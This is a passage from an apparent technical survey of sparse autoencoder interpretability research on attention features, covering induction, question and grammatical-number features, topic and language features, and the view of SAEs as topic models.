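### One feature per token and the size of the dictionary

GELU-2L has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If every token had its own induction feature, this family alone would need a dictionary three times as large as the one the team trained. The 450 features that passed cover less than 1% of the vocabulary. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a full set would need that many features, and any other family with one feature per token would need as many again.

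Most of the missing features are probably for rare tokens. A feature that is useful a few times in a billion tokens does little to reduce an SAE's training loss, so the SAE learns features for more common patterns instead.

A larger dictionary may not solve the problem, because many of the added features may be dead, meaning they never become active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports a much higher share of dead features for attention outputs than for the residual stream. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 active features per token, 69% to 87% of features were dead across three dictionary sizes. With 128 active features per token, the range was 15% to 37%.

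The large number of induction features may also reflect how SAEs work more than how the language model works. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, point out that each SAE feature writes a single direction, whereas a head can copy many kinds of information. An SAE therefore has to split one copying operation into a separate feature for each thing the head copies. They suggest that these features might be better understood as a single behaviour.

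Preliminary results from Anthropic support part of this argument. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a multitoken transcoder, a relative of the SAE, on an 18-layer model. It learns 100,000 features and, for each, the mixture of attention heads that carries it from earlier tokens to later ones. Many induction features had nearly identical mixtures. They used the same attention pattern and differed only in the information they moved, as one would expect if they shared a single mechanism.

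However, the researchers found no clear division between broad copying operations and narrow ones. When they grouped all features by their mixtures of heads, the groups ranged smoothly from small to large. Counting induction features is therefore useful for listing which tokens a model can predict by repetition, but it gives a poor estimate of how many separate mechanisms the model has.

### Matching one token or several

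A single matching token is often weak evidence of what comes next, since a word like "the" may have come before 20 different words in a text. If the two most recent tokens both match an earlier passage, a repeat is much more likely. If "A B C" appeared earlier, long-prefix induction predicts C when "A B" occurs again, whereas short-prefix induction needs only B to recur.

Models often have several induction heads that seem to do the same job, and Kissane and colleagues used SAEs to look for differences between them. In GPT-2 Small, they compared the ten features most strongly attributed to head 5.1 with the ten most strongly attributed to head 5.5. Many of head 5.1's features were active only when at least two tokens matched, which suggested that the two heads specialize.

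They then tested the idea without SAEs. A head's induction score is its average attention to the token that induction predicts. On random sequences with repeats, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 when two or more did. Head 5.5 scored about 0.7 with just one match.

The researchers took examples of long-prefix induction from natural text and replaced A in the repeated "A B" with a random token, so that only B still matched. The score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5 still scored 0.43. Head 5.1 also had a much larger effect on the correct token's logit when the match was longer, while head 5.5 had about the same effect at every length.

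This is good evidence that these two heads differ, since the experiments on random and natural text agree and neither depends on the SAE. It doesn't show that all apparently redundant induction heads differ in this way. Earlier research on a two-layer model without MLPs found long-prefix induction in both heads it examined.

### Duplicate tokens, sequences, names and suppression

In GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues found more families of features that depend on particular earlier tokens. They did not find these families in the two-layer model, but they did not check all of its features.

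| Family | When the feature is active | Main source | Effect on the next token | Main heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | On a token that has occurred before | The earlier copy of that token | Not reported | 3.0 |
| Successor | In a series of numbers, dates or letters | The previous item | Raises the next item | 9.1 |
| Name-mover | Where a name from the text may come next | Earlier mentions of the name | Raises the name strongly | 9.6 and 9.9 |
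| Suppression | After a certain token has occurred | Earlier copies of that token | Lowers the same token | 10.7 |

Duplicate-token and induction features are easy to confuse because both can be active on the second "black" in "The black board faces the black". DFA separates them by showing that the duplicate-token feature draws on the first "black" and the induction feature on "board". Some duplicate-token features also depend on whether the earlier copy came before or after "and".

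A successor feature changes the information it recalls. In "suspects, aged 16 to", one such feature uses "16" to make "17" more likely. A suppression feature uses an earlier token to make the same token less likely, which is the opposite of what a name-mover feature does. Name-mover features were fairly common among the first 30 random features the team examined in late layers, so they may account for a good part of what attention does there.

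The team also found an n-gram feature that completes a common phrase by predicting "half" after a number followed by "and a". This surprised the researchers because the prediction requires several conditions to hold at once, which seems better suited to an MLP than to attention.

The evidence for these families is weaker than for the "board" feature because it comes from dashboards, DFA and head attribution, without the tests of rival hypotheses. Earlier studies that did not use SAEs had already found the same role for most of the main heads, which makes the interpretations more credible. But the researchers therefore knew what to look for, so the list probably favours familiar behaviours.

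### Induction in newer methods and larger models

Induction also appears in larger models, but researchers have studied the mechanism there more closely than the individual features. Jermyn and colleagues found induction features in the 18-layer model using multitoken transcoders. They also found them, along with successor features, using ordinary SAEs on attention outputs. They ask readers to treat these results like remarks at a lab meeting.

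*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces whole attention layers with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) to study where a head attends as well as what it copies. Lorsa uses thousands of small heads that are trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Like an SAE feature, each small head writes only one direction, and only a few are active on any token, but each head also has an attention pattern.

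In Pythia-160M, one of these small heads performs induction for "you". It is active on a word such as "thank" or "with" when the same word came before "you" earlier in the text. About half of it corresponds to head 5.0 of the original model and half to head 5.7, both induction heads. Other small heads perform induction for a wider class of tokens, such as last names, abbreviations or Italian text, so induction features are not always specific to one token. The method also recovered successor, name-mover and copy-suppression behaviour.

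These results show that the families do not depend on one way of training a dictionary. They provide less evidence about scale, because the induction examples come from the small model. For Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues describe small heads for arithmetic and for topics. Their early attempts to find small heads that work together across layers failed, so they have not recovered the pairing of a previous-token head with an induction head using Lorsa.

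Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, traced both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used SAEs on the residual stream to explain attention scores. If the current position has feature activations $a_i$ and an earlier position has activations $b_j$, the score of a head is

$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms for biases and reconstruction errors},$$

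where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are feature directions and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes to the attention.

In one example of induction, the prompt mentions a visit to "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", after which the model predicts "Sally". In the first step, several attention heads carry information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where features for "the last token was 'Aunt'" become active. These heads are more selective than a plain previous-token head because their attention scores come mainly from a match between first-name features at "Sally" and features at "Aunt" for a title before a name.

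In the second step, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because the name belongs to an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally" in about 3 to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is strong causal evidence that the match guides the prediction, at least for this prompt.

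A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows that one head can use several matches at once. When the text ends with a second "Aunt Mary", the feature for "Mary" matches a feature for "the token after 'Mary'" at "Sue". Features for the name of an aunt or uncle also match each other, and both matches raise the attention to "Sue".

Luger and colleagues found still looser matches in the same model. Heads in early layers often copy after an exact match, while heads in the middle layers may match a word with its translation, its opposite or a related word, such as "aunt" with "uncle". One head matches rhymes. When a line of verse ends in "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream" and predicts another line break. The matching is loose, but the head copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. The standard induction score misses such cases because it counts only exact repeats.

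It is still unclear whether Claude 3.5 Haiku has induction features in the narrow sense. Kamath and colleagues report that "say 'Sally'" features are active on the second "Aunt", but these features might also be active when the model predicts "Sally" for some other reason. Kissane and colleagues used the chalkboard sentence to rule out that explanation for "board", but the published work on Claude includes no similar test.

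## Local context features in questions, clauses and grammatical relations

An induction feature is active where one particular token is due to repeat. A local context feature also depends on an earlier token, but it stays active over a short stretch of text, usually until something such as a question mark ends that stretch. In GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues also found features for phrases that one word opens and another completes, such as "either A or B" and "neither C nor D". The feature they describe in most detail, from the same two-layer model and SAE as the "board" feature, is active inside questions that begin with "Which".

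### From "Which" to the question mark

In a question such as "Which brand should I buy?", the model appears to compute the feature as follows:

1. At "Which", the MLP in the first layer writes a direction that identifies the word.
2. At each later token of the question, several attention heads in the second layer attend back to "Which" and copy this information forward.
3. The copied information activates the question feature, which raises the logits of question marks.

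For the first step, *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* reports the same kind of swapping experiment as for "board". The output of the first-layer MLP mattered much more than that of the first attention layer, and the position of "Which" mattered most. In a second SAE, trained on the MLP's output, feature 13570 stood out. The examples that activate it most strongly suggest that it is a token feature for "Which".

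The evidence for this part of the path comes from one prompt, and the team did not test what the token's initial vector contributes directly. Inserting the altered MLP output at the word "look" had a 20% effect, but the reverse swap had none, and this difference remains unexplained.

The second step has broader support. Over ten million tokens, three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance in the feature's DFA. "Which" tokens account for over 50% of the variance across all heads, and over 95% where the activation is above 2. They also contribute the most to each of the three heads individually.

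It is less clear why the feature switches off, since the heads could still attend to "Which" after the question mark. DFA takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the contribution stops. The post suggests that one head might attend to the first token of the current sentence and another to the token after the latest question mark. Either pattern would switch the feature off in the right place, but the team did not test for them. This is a significant gap, because a clear ending distinguishes this family from topic features.

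### Do the heads share one feature?

A single head accounts for 94% of the variance for "board", whereas the "Which" feature is spread over several heads. One possible explanation is attention head superposition, the hypothesis that each head contributes to many tasks and each task uses many heads, much as superposition spreads a concept over many neurons. Anthropic researchers proposed the idea and thought they had demonstrated it in a toy model, but later found flaws in that model.

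The hypothesis is attractive partly because several heads often do the same job where one head with a larger output would seem to be enough. The jobs are also so specialized that a model probably needs to do more of them than it has heads. Sharing jobs could then protect against errors, because if one head misfired because of one job, the outputs of other heads with different sets of jobs would outweigh its output.

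The "Which" feature fits this description in that its main heads copy from the same word and their contributions add up along one direction. Many other features in the SAE also rely on more than one head.

In one text with two questions, however, head 1.7 attended mostly to the more recent "Which", while head 1.3 attended about equally to both, so different mechanisms must determine where they attend. The SAE may have merged two slightly different features, such as "in a 'Which' question now" and "this text contains 'Which' questions". The researchers say that their evidence doesn't settle the matter, and that the term itself is poorly defined. It could mean that heads add their outputs, or that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. DFA can't distinguish these, since it always splits an activation into a sum.

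Readers of the post suggested two other reasons for sharing. One is that each head can write to only a limited number of dimensions, so a model may need a second head once the first has used all of its dimensions. This is plausible but untested. The other is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout would encourage redundancy, but the model was trained without it.

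### Before or after "and"

Some features represent a relation between words in a sentence but are active on only one of them. Kissane and colleagues found examples while studying sentences in which "John and Mary" go to a store and John then gives milk to someone. The text stops before the recipient's name, and GPT-2 Small correctly predicts "Mary". Earlier research had shown that some heads, including induction heads, detect the repeated "John". Other heads pass this information on, and name-mover heads then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary". Part of the information concerned the position of the first "John", but the earlier research had not established exactly what it was.

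The team applied an SAE to the attention output of layer 5 at the second "John". They removed one feature at a time and measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered this difference by more than 0.2 on average when removed. Two of them mark a repeated token whose first copy came before "and", and the third marks one whose first copy came after it.

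This suggested that the model records the side of "and" on which the name stood, which the team tested without using SAEs. They ran the model on altered prompts, took the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name, and inserted them into the original run. They scored the result as

$$\frac{D_{\text{inserted}} - D_{\text{zero}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{zero}}},$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two names' logits and "zero" means setting those outputs to zero. If $D$ were 4 in the original run and 1 with the outputs at zero, a score of 93% would mean a difference of 3.79.

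The first test replaced all the names and added filler at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The score was 93%. The second test changed only "and" to "alongside", and the score fell to 43%. This is strong evidence because the smaller edit lowered the score far more. It also counts against the rival explanation that the model simply records "second name in the sentence", because changing "and" to "alongside" doesn't change the order of the names.

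Setting the outputs to zero removes everything those layers contribute at that token, so it is probably more harmful than removing only the information about position. The remaining 43% therefore does not mean that nearly half of the signal survived. Across six replacements for "and", scores ranged from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus". The high score for "plus" suggests that the features may also respond to similar connecting words. A related feature in layer 3 responds to both "and" and "or".

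Kissane and colleagues also examined one route by which later heads use these features. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in a name-mover head's attention scores along that route. If the repeated name first appeared after "and", the features lowered attention to it there. If it first appeared before "and", they raised attention to the name after "and", which is the correct answer. The earlier account included only the lowered attention to the repeated name. The team could not trace the whole process with SAEs because the SAEs for layer 0 and the late layers reconstructed activations too poorly on this task.

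### Agreement between subject and verb

In "The man that the dogs see", the next verb has to agree with "man", although "dogs" is closer. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues looked for the features that affect this agreement in Pythia-70M, a six-layer open model. They used gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature affects the choice between a singular and a plural verb, and kept the features and connections with the largest estimated effects. These form a circuit, a small network of features that together produce a behaviour.

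When the verb directly follows its subject, features in early layers detect whether the noun is singular or plural, and features in later layers promote the matching verb form. When a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, other features detect the word that opens the clause, such as "that". At the end of the clause, attention moves information about the subject to the last token, where the model predicts the verb. The circuit for a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars", shares over 85% of its features with the one for relative clauses. Many of the same features detect the start of either structure, so the model seems to treat both as interruptions of the main clause.

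*RelP* (2025) recovers agreement circuits from the same SAEs but estimates effects differently. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) intervenes on both attention heads and individual neurons instead of SAE features, and captures most of the agreement behaviour of the larger Pythia-1B with a sparse circuit. These studies are better evidence that models carry grammatical number across a clause than that SAE features are the best units for describing how they do it.

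Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, returned to Pythia-70M with new SAEs and found that gradient estimates can be misleading. For sentences where the verb agrees with a noun inside the relative clause, they found by gradient search only one of the three plural features that the same method had found elsewhere. Yet the other two had strong effects when they changed them by realistic amounts. They therefore measured effects directly. They used 367 pairs of verb forms, such as "is" and "are", because a feature that favours "has" over "have" might concern tense rather than number.

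A large effect also doesn't show that the model uses a feature for a particular purpose. One feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers switched it on at the end of a relative clause. In ordinary text, its activation there tracked whether the noun inside the clause was singular or plural, so the model was not using it for agreement with the main subject.

### A plural feature that spreads through a clause

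Solinsky and Pakhomov found two routes in Pythia-70M for subject-verb agreement across a clause or phrase. One goes directly from the subject to the final token. The other goes through the token right after the subject, such as "that" or "in", where a singular feature and a plural feature have opposing effects on a feature that promotes plural verbs.

This plural feature behaves much like a local context feature. In sentences with a plural main subject and a long relative clause, it is active on every token of the clause, even where no verb is expected. The test sentences stop where the main verb should come, so they don't show whether the feature switches off afterwards.

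This spread contributes to agreement errors. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular to agree with "minister", but the feature is mildly active because of "lawyers" and promotes a plural verb. Removing the feature from the last token eliminated much of this error. Since the route promotes plural verbs better than singular ones, it may also explain why the model has less trouble with "The lawyer that the ministers".

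The study did not explain why a head attends to the subject. The researchers trained SAEs on the queries and keys of individual heads and removed each of the 1,024 features of one important head. Removing a feature weakened the link between subject and verb by more than half in about 11.0% of cases, but removing a random direction did so in 11.6%. These SAEs were therefore no better than chance at finding what guides attention.

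### Plural as the marked form

Nearly all the noun features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found were active on plural nouns, and few were active on singular ones. They conclude that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. To test this, they moved a feature's value between paired sentences such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". Let $B$ measure the preference for singular verbs. The effect of giving the plural sentence the feature's singular value is

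$$\text{strength}_s = \frac{B_{\text{plural, changed}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}.$$

If $B$ is 2 for the singular sentence and −1 for the plural one, and the change raises the plural sentence's $B$ to 1, the strength is 2/3. The strength of the opposite change is calculated the same way. The table gives both strengths for the leading plural feature in each model's initial token vectors, first for removing the plural value, then for adding it.

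| Model | Across a relative clause | Across a prepositional phrase | Inside a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

In the first two models, removing the plural value has a much larger effect than adding it. This fits the hypothesis, because the model should default to singular once the plural marking is gone. Llama shows the opposite pattern, so the supporting evidence there is mainly the shortage of singular features.

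That shortage of singular features is weaker evidence, because SAE training could also produce it. If singular nouns are more common than plural ones, an SAE can absorb "singular" into its decoder bias and activate a number feature only for plurals. Singular features are also not completely absent. Some singular noun features appeared in Pythia-70M with the long relative clauses, and the most important step in choosing a verb was that plural nouns suppressed a singular verb feature.

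The plural features of Pythia-70M also respond to different kinds of words. One is most active on words for people, such as "teachers" and "villagers", another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "screws", and a third on words to do with art, learning and religion. A feature can therefore be syntactic in its effect on the verb and partly semantic in what activates it. The larger models each had one dominant plural feature and fewer others. Some of the division in Pythia-70M may be an artifact of the SAEs. The researchers also found groups of features that behaved almost identically, and they suspect that the SAEs had split single features.

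### Grammatical features shared across languages

One feature that promotes plural verbs in English also raises the scores of "sont" in French, "são" in Portuguese and "hanno" in Italian. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) systematically studied this kind of sharing between languages in Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages.

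The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a grammatical concept from the model's middle layer, for each language and concept, such as number, gender or tense. They used attribution to find the 32 SAE features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. In Llama, removing every feature shared by at least two languages cut the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%, so this small group accounts for most of the drop.

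The probes use the sum of activations over a whole sentence, so this experiment does not show which words the features are active on or for how long. A probe can also rely on information that the model does not use. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed the features during translation, and report that this selectively altered the grammar of the output. The features for different concepts partly overlap. The overlap is 40.6% for singular and masculine, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of concepts, probably because many languages express number and gender in the same word ending.

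### Testing SAEs against known words and positions

In most SAE studies, nobody knows in advance which features a dictionary should contain. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, got around this by using 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The sentences use five verbs and 77 nouns, and each noun can be subject or object, so there are 159 pairs of a word and a syntactic position. They trained SAEs on vectors that represent the whole sentence. For language models, this was the final-layer vector at the full stop.

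A feature's quality for a given pair is the probability that the feature is more active on a random sentence with the pair than on one without it, counting ties as half, so chance is 50%. Ordinary TopK SAEs averaged between 94% and 98% on three language models, but between 73% and 93% on three sentence-embedding models. SAEs trained with the correct pairs as labels scored above 97% on all six. The lowest TopK score, for the embedding model ModernBERT, came from an SAE that explained 98% of the variance, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features match the structure of the sentence.

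The scoring is somewhat generous because the researchers matched each TopK feature to the pair on which it did best in the training sentences, and then averaged over features. An SAE could score well even if several features matched one pair and no feature matched another pair.

Zhang and McCoy also built SAEs from a formula instead of training them in the usual way. They approximated each sentence vector as

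$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}\Big) + b,$$

where $f_i$ is a vector for a word, $r_i$ is a vector for its position, and $\mathrm{vec}$ turns the resulting matrix into one long vector. After learning these vectors along with $W$ and $b$, they could calculate an encoder direction for any pair, such as "actor" as subject. The resulting features scored between 95% and nearly 100%.

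This suggests that the entries in an SAE's dictionary can share parts. An ordinary dictionary needs 154 separate features for 77 nouns in two positions, while the formula needs only 77 word vectors and two position vectors. In language models, the formula explains only 64% to 74% of the variance in the sentence vectors.

The fixed template also limits what the test can show about grammar. The subject is always the first noun and the object always the second, so a feature for "actor" as subject would score the same as one for "actor" as the first noun. Passive sentences could distinguish these features. Zhang and McCoy used some in another experiment, but not to test the SAEs.

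## High-level context features for topics, languages and formats

High-level context features have no closing marker and often stay active through almost an entire text. Kissane and colleagues most closely studied a feature for text about pets, which comes from the same two-layer model and SAE as the "board" and "Which" features.

### The feature for text about pets

When the feature is strongly active, Kissane and colleagues' pet-word proxy nearly always matches it. The feature also directly raises the logits of pet words such as "dog" and "canine".

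DFA shows where the activation comes from. Pet words account for most of the variance, and for over 90% where the activation is above 2. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* reports that head 1.1 attends heavily to these words. Kissane and colleagues conclude that a single attention head is a natural way to compute such a feature:

1. At each pet word, the vector already identifies the word, so the head can produce a key that means "pet word here".
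2. At every later token, the head produces a query that matches this key, whatever the token is.
3. The head copies information from the pet words it finds, and this activates the feature.

Unlike the "Which" feature, the pet feature needs no mechanism for switching off.

A simplified head shows how the activation would behave. Suppose that a text has $n$ tokens so far, that $m$ of them are pet words, and that the head gives pet words an attention score of $c$ and all other tokens a score of 0. After the softmax, the total weight on pet words is

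$$\frac{m\,e^{c}}{m\,e^{c} + (n-m)}.$$

With $c = 5$, this gives:

| Tokens so far | Pet words | Weight on pet words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 60% |
| 100 | 3 | 82% |
| 100 | 10 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 60% |

One pet word in 100 tokens has the same effect as ten in 1,000, so this head measures the proportion of pet words rather than their number. If the text changes subject, the weight falls slowly as other tokens accumulate. That would explain why such features have no clear end, although real heads may also favour recent tokens.

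Some attention heads may promote tokens related to many different subjects. In GPT-2 Small, the ten features most strongly attributed to head 5.10 all look like context features, and each raises the logits of tokens related to its context. Kissane and colleagues cautiously labelled the head polysemantic because some of the contexts are unrelated, but they note that it could also count as a general "context" head.

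Theoretical work makes this kind of attention plausible. In *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, Li, Li and Risteski (2023) found that words from the same topic attend to each other more, on average, than words from different topics. They used mathematical analysis and experiments on Wikipedia and artificial documents. This result doesn't quite account for the pet feature, which is also active on words like "the" that belong to no topic.

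### Topic words and topics

The DFA result also suggests that if over 90% of a strong activation comes from a short list of words, the feature may only detect pet words, without representing the subject in any richer sense.

A story about a pet that uses none of the usual words could help distinguish between these possibilities, as could a text full of pet words on another subject, such as a review of hot dog stands. Kissane and colleagues do not report such a test for this feature, though they did for "board", using the chalkboard sentence. Their proxy can't distinguish between the possibilities either, because it relies on the same words.

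DFA shows which tokens the information came from, but not everything that information contained. By the second layer, the vector at "dog" may already reflect that the previous word was "hot". A head that copied only from "dog" could still distinguish pets from food. This is more likely in larger models, where many layers process a word before a given head attends to it.

A single feature can draw on "dog", "canine" and "veterinary" only if these words have something in common in the model's activations. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) found that the name of a class activates many of the same features as examples of that class. They trained an SAE for each attention head on examples of animal classes, leaving out class words such as "fish". They then compared the 32 features most active on the class word with the 32 most often active on its examples.

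| Class | Shared features, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Mammals | 15 |
| Birds | 22 |
| Fish | 23 |
| Reptiles | 25 |

Saurez and colleagues attribute the overlap to the linear operations that pass information through a model. A later component can read "fish" with the same linear operation in every context only if the relevant information lies in the same directions each time. The representation of the class word should therefore point in roughly the same direction as those of its examples.

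The overlap is large, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many features "fish" shares with examples of birds. Some of the shared features could represent animals in general, or the form of the prompts. In a separate test that compared classes, 97.6% of Llama-3-8B's attention heads produced vectors for class words that were closer on average to examples of their own class than to those of other classes. This supports a general link between class words and their examples, but the test used the heads' outputs directly, so it doesn't show that the 15 to 25 shared features are specific to a class.

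The paper's appendix describes the animal examples as species names. The result therefore concerns how a model groups related words. A topic feature needs this grouping, but the result doesn't show whether a feature stays active through a passage.

A model may also represent a subject with many features together. Luo and colleagues tested this with SAEs that learn how long each feature persists. They took a piece of text and added a new document after it, on either the same subject or a different one. The features that usually accompany a given feature were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. Even if one feature activates only on words about pets, the whole group could track the subject more fully.

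### Scripts, languages and encodings

Some high-level context features respond to a script, a language or an encoding. Bricken and colleagues studied features for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 in a one-layer model. For each one, they found a closely matching feature in a second model trained from a different random start, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92.

Each feature's correlation with a proxy was 0.80 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic and 0.55 for Hebrew. In the DNA examples where the feature and proxy disagreed, the proxy was usually wrong; for instance, it missed sequences written with spaces. Some Hebrew tokens activate a second feature instead, which completes characters that the tokenizer has split. In larger dictionaries, base64 text is also split among multiple features.

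Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. They found many single-token features but could not make sense of the others, some of which were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code. This is good evidence that interpretable context features reflect what the model has learned, not only patterns in the text.

A feature can stay active over a long passage without using context. Almost every token in an Arabic text is in Arabic script, so a feature could stay active for a page by responding to each token separately. DNA is different because a token such as "CAT" also occurs in ordinary text. The DNA feature sometimes misses the first few tokens of a sequence, which is consistent with it depending on earlier tokens.

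Researchers can separate the two influences by studying languages that share an alphabet. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for features whose average activation was much higher in one language than in nine others. They then took sentences ending in a noun and replaced the noun with its translation into another language.

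In Gemma 2 2B, putting Spanish text before French and Korean nouns raised the activation of the Spanish feature on those nouns, though not to its level on Spanish nouns. It also lowered the activation of the French feature on the French nouns. The features therefore depend on both the word and its context. The test used only five basic sentences per language, but the same pattern reportedly appears in other languages and models.

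Deng and colleagues also removed the directions of the two strongest features for a language from the model's activations, and the model's loss rose much more in that language than in others. The features are not entirely language-specific, since in six layers the second-strongest French feature was also one of the two strongest for Spanish.

A larger search covered 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, selected features that met three conditions:

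- The feature is active on more than 10% of the tokens in one language.
- It is active somewhere in at least 98% of the examples in that language.
- In every other language, the share of tokens on which it is active is less than half as large.

Only 540 of about two million features qualified. The researchers counted how often each language's features were active, and from those counts they could identify the language of a text about as well as fastText, a widely used classifier.

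These conditions do not require continuous activity, so a token feature that is active on one common French word in every sentence could pass. A feature may also represent more than the language. The automatic description of one English feature mentions conversational idioms and filler words, while that of another mentions the numbers, dates and proper nouns of formal writing. Andrylie and colleagues have shown that these features are useful for recognizing languages, but they can't determine with this method how many are context features.

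### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

Researchers used statistics to find topics in text long before SAEs. The classic method is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), from 2003. It assumes that every document has a mixture of topics, $\theta$, such as 70% pets and 30% cooking. To produce each word, the model draws a topic from this mixture and then a word from that topic's word distribution. Fitting LDA to a collection means finding the mixtures and word distributions that best explain the documents, without regard to word order.

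Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that an SAE does something very similar. They replace the document's words with an embedding $D$, a single vector that represents the whole document. Instead of drawing words, their model draws $N$ contributions and adds them up:

$$D = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n w_n + \varepsilon.$$

For each contribution, it draws a topic from $\theta$, a direction $w_n$ near that topic's average direction, and a positive strength $\lambda_n$. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

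The derivation of the SAE loss assumes that there are very many small contributions, that each points exactly along its topic's average direction, and that the total strengths of different topics are independent. If $s$ is the total strength of all contributions, topic $k$ contributes $a_k = s\,\theta_k$. With $s = 10$, the example document has $a = (7, 3)$. The embedding is then

$$D = Wa + \varepsilon,$$

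where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions. This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, with $a$ as the feature activations.

The remaining question is which $a$ best explains a given embedding. Girrbach and Akata use the maximum a posteriori estimate, which is the most probable value given both the data and the prior assumptions. They give $s$ a gamma distribution with shape $\kappa$ and rate $\beta$, and $\theta$ a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_k$. The most probable values minimize

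$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa \rVert_2^2 + \beta s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log \theta_k.$$

If $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ equal 1, both logarithmic terms vanish. The proportions in $\theta$ add up to one, so $s$ is the sum of the activations. Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ leaves

$$\lVert D - Wa \rVert_2^2 + 2\sigma^2\beta \sum_k a_k,$$

which is the original SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. For TopK SAEs, a fixed limit on the number of active topics takes the place of the penalty.

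One step in the derivation replaces the actual shares of the topics' strengths with the document's mixture $\theta$. This is accurate only when $\kappa$ is large, but the L1 penalty requires $\kappa = 1$, where the actual shares can be far from $\theta$.

The same loss follows from any model that adds up directions with exponentially distributed strengths and Gaussian noise, so the directions need not be topics. The argument shows that an SAE can be interpreted as a topic model, but what its features represent depends on the vectors it is trained on. An SAE trained on single tokens, for example, could satisfy the same equations with features for commas. Girrbach and Akata use document embeddings, which mostly reflect what a whole text is about, though they can also reflect its style, sentiment and length.

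### Building topics from features

An SAE has thousands of features, while analysts usually want a few dozen or a few hundred topics, each with a list of typical words. Girrbach and Akata get from one to the other in three steps:

1. They train an SAE with 3,072 features on the document embeddings.
2. For each feature, they learn a distribution over 5,000 words that predicts which words occur in documents where the feature is active. A separate distribution accounts for words that are common everywhere.
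3. They represent each feature by the average meaning of its most probable words, using standard word vectors, and group similar features into topics.

Changing the number of topics requires only a new grouping, not a new SAE.

They compared the SAE topics with those from eight neural topic models on five text collections, including news stories, reviews and tweets. In one test, a language model had to pick out the intruder among six words, five of them top words from one topic and the sixth from another. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. With 50 topics, the model was right 54% of the time for the SAE method and 45% for the next best method. With 500 topics, it was right 40% and 32% of the time. The SAE method ranked second on how much its topics differed from one another.

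Coherent word lists do not prove that a method assigns the right topics to documents, and the comparison did not include LDA. In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) addressed both points by running LDA on SAE features instead of words and comparing the topics with human-assigned categories. The table gives the micro-F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Collection | LDA on words | Best neural topic model | LDA on SAE features |
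|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Web of Science | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Reuters | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

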